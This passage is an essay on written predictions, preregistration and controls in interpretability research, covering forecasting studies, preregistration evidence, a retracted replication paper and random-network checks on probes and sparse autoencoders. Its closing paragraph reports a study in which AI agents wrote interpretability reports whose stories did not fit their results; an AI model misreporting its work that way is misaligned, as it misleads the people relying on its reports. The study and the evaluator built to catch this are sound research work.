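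A study by Fischhoff and Beyth, summarised by Fischhoff, provides the clearest case for recording predictions. In early 1972, just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the probability of events such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

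The forecasters in the Nixon study had all made explicit numerical predictions and still misremembered them, so a prediction evidently has to be available when the result comes in. A researcher who says "I give it 70%" aloud and then runs the cell is also relying on memory, which a written entry makes unnecessary. The Nixon study had no group that kept its estimates at hand, so it did not test whether a written entry also makes the result feel less inevitable or makes rival explanations easier to take seriously.

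The false memories also hid the forecasters' mistakes from them. Events they had originally called very unlikely happened more often than they had predicted, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Someone relying on those memories would conclude that their sense of what was unlikely had been excellent and see no reason to change it. Feedback can hardly improve calibration if people compare the results with predictions they never made, so a written record is necessary for learning from it, though having one doesn't guarantee that a researcher will improve.

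### How well people foresee research results

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked people to forecast the results of an experiment on pay and effort. Their collaborator Eva Vivalt describes it in a talk, *Forecasting Research Results*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, alternately pressed the A and B keys as fast as they could for ten minutes under different pay schemes. One scheme paid an extra cent for every 100 points after a two-week delay, and another paid the same after four weeks. Forecasters predicted the effects of the schemes before seeing the results. Their predictions differed from the results but were somewhat correlated with them.

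Full professors were about as accurate as graduate students, and no more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Vivalt pointed out that the workers had relevant expertise, since they could think back to studies they had taken part in. Experience with the particular task may matter more than seniority. If that carries over to interpretability, someone who has spent a week patching GPT-2 small could forecast its behaviour as well as a senior researcher who hasn't worked with it. This is only an analogy, since the key-pressing experiment tested human effort, and Vivalt expects expertise to matter more on some other subjects.

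Earlier results also predict new ones poorly. When Vivalt used a database of evaluations of social programmes to predict the effect found in another study, the typical error was larger than the effect. A typical programme has too few studies, and the places studied differ too much, for a statistical model to work well. Vivalt argues that people combine scattered observations in ways they couldn't easily explain, and that their forecasts are worth collecting if they carry some information.

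Vivalt, DellaVigna and Pope have argued for routinely collecting forecasts of research results, and have worked on a shared platform for it. Some of their reasons apply directly to a small team. A zero effect, which journal editors tend to find dull, becomes interesting if most forecasters expected a large one. Forecasts can also show which outcomes people already predict well, so that researchers can focus on the others. Over many studies, a platform can identify people who forecast unusually well.

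It also matters when researchers look at other people's forecasts. Researchers who want help designing an experiment need to see them early, but those who want to show that they didn't adjust the analysis to produce a surprise should wait until the analysis is finished. Vivalt wants the platform to record when each researcher saw the forecasts. On an interpretability team, a colleague who hasn't seen the plots could write down a forecast and keep it private until the run is over. This would also give the team a view from someone with less at stake in the claim.

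### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 405 questions about the results of experiments in recent physics, chemistry and biology papers. Specialists chose papers published after March 2025 so that the language models being tested would not have seen the results during training. Each question described the set-up and the measurements and asked for the outcome. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% asked for an answer in words and 28% asked for a number, which had to fall within a range the specialists considered reasonable. Building the set took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

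A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. They were right about 20% of the time overall, 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. The team wanted questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, and an outsider who reads a description knows less than the person who has been running the experiment for a year, so these figures don't show how often scientists foresee their own results.

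The experts knew fairly well which of their predictions to trust. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. Their accuracy also rose with their stated confidence.

The 80% figure describes a minority of the answers. If the experts were right at least 5% of the time at every level below 5, then at most a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating, because otherwise their overall accuracy would be above 20%. Suppose that exactly a fifth did, and that the experts were right 5% of the time on the rest. An expert who gave every answer a credence of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.16. Giving the top-rated answers a credence of 80% and the rest 5% would lower the score to 0.07 with the same number of correct answers.

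Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration. Their figures don't establish calibration in the stricter sense of a match between credences and outcomes, because a rating of 5 is not a probability, so there is no way to tell whether 80% is too high or too low for it. The ratings do show that experts can sort questions by how predictable they are. That would be enough for a small team to form a useful rule, since it could concentrate on recording predictions that its members think are feasible but not certain. A prediction with a feasibility of 1 is close to a guess, and its failure is weak evidence about the hypothesis.

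The fifteen language models got between 14% and 26% right, so the best of them beat the experts on accuracy. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whether they rated their confidence high or low, and whether or not they considered the outcome predictable. The human experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Companies have released considerably stronger models since, which may score above 26%. A team that asks a model for a forecast should still check the model's credences against results before relying on them.

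Background facts selected by human specialists raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. But most models did worse when they first wrote their own background notes than when they had no notes, so fluent reasoning before a prediction is not evidence that the prediction is better.

The form of the question also made a large difference, with the models doing best on multiple choice and worst on numbers. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer in words, accuracy fell, although the experiments were the same. Similarly, "Layers 7 to 9 will have the largest effect", chosen from four groups, is a much easier prediction than "patching will change the year in 63% of sentences, give or take 3". Researchers who track their accuracy will therefore seem to have become better forecasters if they switch from numerical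 predictions to multiple choice.

SciPredict excludes computational fields and warns that prediction may work differently there. Predictions in interpretability could be more accurate because a researcher can run dozens of similar analyses on the same model in a day and quickly learn what to expect. They could also be less accurate because there is far less settled theory about neural networks than about chemistry. The experts' 20% accuracy is therefore not an estimate for the date project. SciPredict also can't show whether feedback improves calibration, since it compares the experts' ratings with their answers, not their early predictions with later ones.

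### Are machine-learning results predictable?

AI researchers disagreed about how predictable research results are in a 2021 forum exchange. One participant had estimated that more than 80% of the work behind a published paper goes into results that its authors can predict once they have the concept. On this view, most experiments are done to get an idea working and to persuade other people, and a recorded prediction would mostly confirm what everybody already knew.

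Another participant replied by going through their own AI papers and found only two in which they could have predicted how the experiments would turn out with the first algorithm they tried. One was meant to communicate an existing idea. The other reported baseline results for comparison in a later project, and the participant wasn't sure they had foreseen even those. In the more typical projects, the central idea survived, but the first version of the algorithm failed in some cases, and the team needed experiments to find out why.

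This count is one person's recollection in hindsight. But hindsight bias makes past results look more predictable than they were, so it would tend to raise the count of predictable papers. A count of two is therefore more persuasive evidence that results are hard to predict than a count of twenty would have been that they are easy to predict.

The same researcher suggested why results can instead seem easy to predict. Readers of a finished paper know that it was published, which probably would not have happened if the algorithm had failed. The introduction was also written after the authors learned what the algorithm did well. If a method meant to raise final scores only learns faster, the introduction will be about learning faster. People who have practised predicting results from such papers may conclude that most results in the field are foreseeable, and then find a project still under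 way strangely uncertain. The researcher called this view cynical and did not claim to know that it was true.

The first participant largely conceded, withdrawing the 80% estimate and agreeing that a strong story about why a result should occur is not enough to predict it. The prediction does become trivial, though, once the reader knows that the story made it into a paper. They also suggested that the two sides had different kinds of science in mind. In fields with good theory, experiments mostly serve to convince others that the theory is correct, whereas in fields where plausible ideas are easy to come up with and usually wrong, researchers need experiments to find out which ideas are right. Informal interpretability looks much more like the second kind, where researchers learn the most from making predictions.

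SciPredict gives this explanation some indirect support. Its questions include the set-up but leave out the authors' story about the result, and experts with the right background answer only one in five correctly. The low score could be partly due to the difficulty of the chosen questions. A direct test would give one group of readers the introduction and methods of an interpretability post and another group only the methods, then compare their predictions.

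An incident from the exchange shows hindsight affecting how people interpreted new results. The researcher gave a talk that included some results they found confusing, because they had expected something else. Many people in the room thought for a while and then explained why the results were just what one should expect. The researcher remembered some of them saying that the results weren't surprising. The researcher was unconvinced and kept looking. A mathematical result the code relied on turned out to give extremely noisy estimates in that setting. After the team derived a better version, the results matched the researcher's original expectation.

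The audience had produced sensible explanations for noise. A recorded prediction would not have located the fault, but in this case a firm prior expectation gave someone a reason to search for one. But researchers who look for errors only when a result contradicts their prediction will fix the bugs that count against their hypothesis and leave the ones that support it. To avoid this, they have to check the code just as carefully when the prediction comes true.

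### A trial with interpretability researchers

None of these studies randomly assigned interpretability researchers to record predictions or to work as usual. The participants were mostly students, online workers, and experts in other sciences. Interpretability has public forecasts, including one set by readers of a project on a maze-solving network and another by the researcher Stephen Casper, but neither set had a comparison group.

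A trial of written predictions would be feasible, because small models are free and the work is quick. Each researcher could get the same model and an unexplained behaviour, and have two days to make one claim about its mechanism. Half would write down a prediction and a credence before every follow-up analysis. The others would spend the same few minutes writing notes on their method, because a pause alone might improve the work. People who didn't know which group a claim came from would then test it on new prompts and on retrained copies of the model.

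The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the claims hold up without recorded predictions and 70% hold up with them, which would be an impressive improvement for a habit that takes a minute or two. The organisers would need about 93 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. With a smaller trial, they could still measure whether the predictions reduce hindsight bias by asking everyone at the end how surprising each result was and what they had expected. That trial would probably be too small to show whether the findings had become more reliable.

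## Sciences that adopted preregistration, before and after

Over the past 25 years, many researchers in medicine, psychology and economics began to register their plans publicly, so others could compare results published with and without a plan. These comparisons are a rough substitute for the missing randomized trial of preregistration. Nobody assigned the researchers at random, and the comparisons disagree.

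### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether it worked, in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publishing on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry where registering meant naming the primary outcome.

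Unpublished failures probably explain little of the gap, because Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials, which nearly always get published. The choice of outcome could explain much more. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure primary, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is almost the old rate. The range depends on how many of the two real successes were among the twelve. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no primary outcome, which would have made switching outcomes easy, though none of this proves that earlier researchers did so.

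The main confound is the date. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop. The institute became much more involved in running its trials, and ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration was the cause.

Of the 25 later trials on their list, 18 were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of these teams probably registered after they had begun. They may still have registered before seeing any results, since large trials often keep the results from the researchers until the end.

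Other evidence from medicine is mixed. An unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys found no change in results close to the cut-off for statistical significance after medical journals began to require registration. A 2022 study by Oostrom found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced the bias from company sponsorship. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) mentions both studies.

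### When journals accept papers before the results

The largest difference comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the researchers collect the data. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 psychology registered reports they could find up to November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

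Part of the gap must come from failed studies that nobody publishes. But suppose ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time and every success is published. Successes would then make up 96% of published papers only if about one failure in thirty were published. That seems too few, so other causes probably contribute. Researchers may adjust ordinary analyses until they work. They may also save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since a paper accepted in advance will be published even if the hypothesis fails. This second possibility is the main confound, since it could widen the gap without any self-deception.

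Parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy and moving objects by thought, is a useful check because if those powers don't exist, every hypothesis in the field is false and about 5% of tests should succeed by luck. It therefore serves as a control, much as an untrained network does in interpretability. *Registered reports*, an analysis of an early version of the format in parapsychology, found that 11 of 131 tests in registered reports were significant (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 in other papers (28.4%). Given the small number of tests, 8.4% is compatible with 5%, but 28.4% is too high, so either the authors or the journal must have been selecting results. However, the authors who chose the early format may have been more careful to begin with.

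Registered reports may also improve the research itself. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous in their methods and analysis, and no less novel or creative.

### Preregistration without a guaranteed paper

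Registered reports are too different from notebook entries to be much of a comparison. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded them from *Preregistration in practice*, so that study is a closer one. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others from the same year that cited similar literature. They predicted that the preregistered studies would report fewer positive results, but the share was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

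Preregistered studies tended to be better prepared. Of these studies, 55% included a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 participants in preregistered studies and 116 in the others. More careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so preregistration itself may not have caused these differences.

The equal shares of positive results are weaker evidence than they look, because van den Akker and colleagues had to count results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, they looked for results that matched the registered hypotheses. The other studies had no registered hypotheses, so the team counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor tests that the researchers may not have cared about. Those tests probably lowered the share of positive results in that group, which could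 hide a real difference. They also help explain why the share for ordinary papers is so far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found by taking only the first hypothesis. Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results among preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports.

In economics, trials registered with a detailed plan can be compared with trials that were only registered, because the American Economic Association's registry asks for basic information about a trial and makes the analysis plan optional. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomized trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 papers as preregistered, of which 44 had a plan.

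One study examined results near the 5% significance threshold. If nobody selects results, about as many should fall just short of the threshold as just past it. A pile-up just past it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals rejected papers whose results weren't. Registration alone had no detectable effect on this pile-up. Among the registered papers, though, results near the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant in papers with an analysis plan.

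A second method estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean both were equally likely to be published.

| Papers | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered, all | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Papers that were registered without a plan look worse than papers that weren't registered at all. A short registry entry can hardly have made the research worse, so different kinds of researchers or projects probably end up in each group. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that detailed plans work where bare registrations fail. When Brodeur and colleagues compared papers that had plans with unregistered ones, the difference near the 5% threshold was no longer significant. The advantage of a plan also disappeared at the looser 10%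 threshold. Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might not help as much if journals made them compulsory.

Brodeur and colleagues call their whole study exploratory, including the comparison of papers with and without plans, which they hadn't planned to make. They did post a plan, but by then they had already collected the test results and couldn't prove that they hadn't started analysing them. An interpretability researcher who writes down predictions with a model already loaded likewise can't prove that they hadn't already looked at results.

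The definition of preregistration was also loose. A paper counted if its authors registered before the trial ended, and only 29 papers met the stricter definition of registering before it began. There was still a bump just past the 5% threshold under the stricter definition.

### Departing from the plan

A plan can restrain researchers only if they follow it, or admit where they didn't. Researchers in many fields often depart from their plans without saying so. The exact rate is hard to measure because someone has to compare each plan with the finished paper and decide what counts as a departure.

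Brodeur and colleagues compared the outcomes reported in 83 preregistered papers with those in the registrations. About a third of the estimates used an outcome that the registration didn't mention. Forty papers reported only registered outcomes, 35 mixed registered and unregistered ones, and eight reported no registered outcome at all. They didn't count how many authors disclosed the change, so we can't tell how often it was concealed. But they note that economics has no norm of disclosing departures from a registration, so readers would often have to find them themselves.

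Researchers also leave out some of what they tested and measured. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Franco and colleagues, who compared published reports of social science experiments with the original project records. About 40% of the reports left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome from the questionnaire.

Vague plans make departures harder to see. Brodeur and colleagues contrast "health outcomes" with "incidence of cardiac arrest". Almost any medical result fits the first, but very few fit the second. In their sample, 74% of the estimates in papers with vague registrations matched a registered outcome, compared with 68% in papers with specific ones, probably because vague registrations are harder to depart from. The prediction "Layer 9 will matter for dates" is vague in the same way, because many different results would fit it.

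Disclosing a departure from a preregistered plan takes little space. Van den Akker and colleagues had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but left them out after realizing that including them would make their two groups less comparable. They explained the change and also reported the analysis they had originally planned, so a reader who disagrees with the change can use that result instead. Both analyses led to the same conclusion.

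### A retracted paper about rigour

These comparisons all concern which results people report. None tested whether preregistered findings are more likely to replicate, which is what a reader of an interpretability post would most like to know. The best-known paper that tried to show they replicate more often was retracted.

In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* about 16 new findings from four psychology laboratories. The laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods, then tried to replicate one another's findings. According to the abstract, reproduced in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), 86% of the replications produced the expected effect. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as in the original. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural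 sciences*, a much larger project from 2026, replicated only about half of 164 papers.

In *The Reforms Are Working*, the Center for Open Science presented the paper as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can make findings more replicable. The center promotes preregistration and runs the registry that many psychologists use, and its executive director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper.

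Even if every number was right, the study had no comparison group of laboratories working without these practices, so it couldn't show that the practices caused the high rate. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the study with the project's public records and found a more serious problem. The study said that its analyses of replicability had been preregistered, but they had not been. The researchers had originally set out to study not replicability but the "decline effect", the idea that a finding may shrink merely because scientists keep investigating it.

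In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) describes a further problem with the pilot studies, in which the laboratories first looked for effects worth testing. The replication paper said that every pilot had to be preregistered, but an early draft had left this to each laboratory, and Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, could find only a handful of the plans. If the laboratories ran many pilots and kept the most promising effects, the 86% replication rate is due more to that selection, and to the large confirmatory studies that followed, than to preregistration.

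The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the paper misstated what the project was designed to test, wrongly claimed that its main analyses were preregistered, used measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and had incomplete reporting.

The authors accepted part of this. Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes them as writing, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." Boing Boing (2024) reports that the journal invited them to submit a new manuscript and that they planned to. They promised to correct the inaccuracies and to consider the other criticisms while revising. Hullman objects that the authors made the retraction sound like the result of a mistaken statement about a few analyses, when the problems went much further. In a comment on Hullman's post, Andrew Gelman agrees that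 the problems were real but points out that a great many published papers have the same problems and are never retracted.

The retraction removes a piece of evidence that preregistration improves replication, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails to do so. The case also shows that experience doesn't prevent such problems, since several of the paper's authors had spent years explaining to others why exploratory results shouldn't be presented as confirmatory. According to Hullman, two reviewers had asked about missing details about the pilots before publication, but the paper came out anyway.

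As *An own-goal in replication science* points out, preregistration apparently revealed that the study had begun as something else. Establishing this took two outsiders who were willing to read the public files, and a journal investigation that lasted more than seven months. The outsiders could not have read the records if they had been kept only in a notebook on a researcher's laptop.

### What a two-person team can borrow

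A registered report involves outside review and guaranteed publication, which a notebook entry does not. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes to the plan must also be minor and need an editor's approval. Any of these differences could explain some of the drop from 96% to 44%. The written prediction may explain very little of it, which would be consistent with the nearly equal shares in *Preregistration in practice*.

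The heart trials are a better guide to what a small team might gain, because naming a primary outcome takes one sentence. In the date project, the researchers could choose one of their three measures as primary before running the new sentences. They could still report the other two, as the later heart trials did with their secondary outcomes, but success on either wouldn't make up for failure on the primary measure. Economics offers weaker support for also writing down the exact analysis.

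A small team can also imitate the guarantee of publication by agreeing, before the final run, to post the outcome whatever it is. This is easier on a blog than in a journal because no editor can reject a dull result. But nobody would enforce the agreement, and writing up a failed result takes an afternoon that the team would rather spend on something new. If they post the plan publicly first, readers can at least ask what happened when no result follows.

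Outside review is harder to replace. Two people who have spent three days on the same hunch are likely to miss the same problems, and both want the post to succeed. A colleague who hasn't seen the plots could read the plan before the run and compare it with the draft afterwards, which might take twenty minutes for a half-page plan. Protzko and colleagues' paper received this check only after publication.

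## Interpretability findings explained after the fact

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some whose signal seemed to follow the photographs. In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method produces for a system known not to contain the mechanism in question. A network with random weights is a convenient test case because it has learned nothing. The paper lists published examples involving probes, SAEs, circuit searches and heat maps meant to show which parts of an input influenced a model's output.

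In one paper, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

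The trained model sometimes does better in this comparison. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using only the trained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network, the probes scored about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38, and probes on the final layers of the trained model scored clearly higher than that. The model had learned some geography in its later layers, but much less than the raw score suggests.

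This check takes little compute for a small model. If a researcher runs the same analysis on 20 random copies and none scores as high as the real model, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

### Sensible features in a random network

Researchers often judge an SAE by having a language model describe its features and then testing the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether this procedure can distinguish a trained network from a random one.

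They used models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model they prepared several untrained versions. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. A third was the model before training. They also made a version on which the method should fail, by feeding the trained model new random noise each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent vector.

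They then trained SAEs on the layers of every version, using 100 million words and pieces of words, and picked 100 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read the passages where the feature was most active and wrote a short description. It then used the description to judge whether the feature had been active on marked words in a set of passages. A useless description scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

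In the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. The version fed noise scored close to 0.5, so the procedure can produce a poor score. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model. Someone who knew that study could reasonably have assumed the control had already been run, but its result didn't hold for larger models.

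Heap and colleagues suspect that some of the structure comes from language itself. Most concepts come up rarely, so text is already a sparse mixture that an SAE can separate, and random layers may preserve or even sharpen that structure. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both possibilities.

They had expected random networks to give simple features and trained networks to give more abstract ones. To check, they measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In the trained models the spread grew from early layers to late ones, while in the random networks most features stayed tied to one word or a few. The SAEs had therefore picked up something that came from training and that the usual score did not reflect.

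Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze each feature's direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. At one setting, this SAE reproduced the network's activations much less well than an ordinary one, scoring 0.58 against 0.85. But at another setting, both kinds of SAE scored 0.70 on how well their single best feature could identify a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

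The paper's closest match on descriptions is less convincing. SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet the 0.8 limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the paper's main model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a lot.

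Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### A chosen story and a missing control

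Suppose a researcher about to train an SAE on Pythia-6.9B predicts, with a credence of 0.9, that "a language model will be able to describe most of these features." The prediction comes true and earns an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But it would also have come true for a network with random weights, so its success is almost no evidence that the features show what the network learned.

Recording a prediction guards against choosing an explanation to fit the result, because the researcher can't change the prediction afterwards. It doesn't replace a control, because the prediction could still come true for a reason other than the one the researcher proposed.

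The researcher could instead predict that features from the trained network will score at least 0.1 higher than features from a random copy. Suppose this result has a 70% chance of occurring if the features reflect learning and a 5% chance if they don't. Success then multiplies the odds that the features reflect learning by 14, and failure cuts those odds to about a third. The prediction is useful because it gives the researcher a result to expect if the hypothesis is false, namely that the two scores will be about the same.

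Writing down what result to expect if a hypothesis is false can lead a researcher to think of a control, but it doesn't replace running it. Before Heap and colleagues' experiment, many people would have guessed that an SAE trained on a random network produces gibberish. They might have written "if the network has learned nothing, the descriptions will do no better than chance" and then taken good scores as strong evidence of learning. The prediction would have covered both possibilities and still misled them, because they had guessed what a random network does instead of testing one.

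These demands apply to claims, not to the exploration that comes before them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, so the date researcher doesn't need to prepare twenty random networks before looking at a first plot.

### A neuron that changed its meaning

A similar problem had already come up with single neurons. Researchers often interpret neurons, as they do SAE features, by reading the sentences that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

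To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, and some held random sentences. Two people judged each set. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

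Some of the patterns the annotators saw were therefore real, but they had little to do with the neurons. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction often resemble one another. Because each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, the same direction leads to different sentences in each. The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns too, since one found them at nearly three times the rate of another.

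A researcher who saw the Quora questions and predicted that the next few would also be about songs might well have been right, and would have become more confident in a wrong interpretation. The same prediction about Wikipedia would have exposed the error immediately. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the problem in much this way. In their pilot work on one dataset, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but these disappeared when the researchers tried to confirm them on another. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

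Later researchers have followed this advice to varying degrees. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that each neuron's most activating prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. This is a weaker check than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used, because the pattern doesn't have to hold in each part separately.

### The dispute over patching a direction

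The sentences that activate a neuron most show only what correlates with its activity. Activation patching should be more reliable because it changes the network's activations and measures the effect on the output. A more precise form of patching replaces only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, which supposedly carries one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this form can also mislead.

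The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns whatever number it receives. Given the number *x*, the disconnected unit holds *x* but has no link to the output, the dormant unit always holds 0, and the working unit holds *x*. The output is twice the dormant unit plus the working unit. If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the disconnected and dormant units equally, the three units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the effect we would expect if the direction stored the input, although neither unit contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

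Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence like "Mary and John came in, and John handed the milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names, and found one in a part of layer 8 that seemed from earlier work to contribute very little to the task. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, using the log odds between the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

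| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole of that part of layer 8 | −8% |
| The direction found there | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected portion | 13.5% |
| A direction in the main stream of activations between layers | 140.7% |
| The same direction in the main stream without its disconnected portion | 127.5% |

Suppose the researcher had written down a prediction that patching the layer 8 direction would weaken the model's preference. This would not have caught the problem, because the search had looked for a direction with that effect and the prediction was very likely to come true. To catch it, the researcher would have had to predict that the effect would survive without the disconnected portion, as it did in the main stream.

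Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as an ordinary feature of how a network arranges its representations. They also argued that directions everyone accepts fail the test. When they removed the disconnected portion from the direction of the working unit in the toy network, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

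That number depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed, since the removal makes it shorter. Wu and colleagues left it short. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to full length, and the output is then 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and 2.6 when left short. Under either method, the test fails to single out the misleading direction in the toy network, which supports the broader complaint in the reply.

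The two teams also disagreed about what counts as an effect. Patching the layer 8 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the change in odds, because several parts of a network often favor the same answer, and one of them may matter without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues objected that, by this measure, a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing half of the preference. That is true, but GPT-2's preference was typically about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change, leaving roughly 6 to 1.

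Nobody disputed the data, since Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figure. If the researchers had set a decision rule before the search, fixing the measure and the threshold, neither side could have suspected the other of choosing the measure that suited its case.

Wu and colleagues raise a standard objection to another of the experiments, which is that Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair instead of on held-out data. Such a direction would probably fail on any other facts.

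According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm, including this kind of search, can produce explanations for random networks. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one, which makes it harder to argue that an SAE finds the one true set of features.

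### When AI agents write the explanation

AI agents can now carry out an interpretability project from plan to report, and some of their reports tell a story that plainly doesn't fit the results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 projects. Agents replicated published findings in ten of them and explored open questions in another ten, and people wrote the remaining ten. They built an AI evaluator that reads a project's report, runs its code and compares the two.

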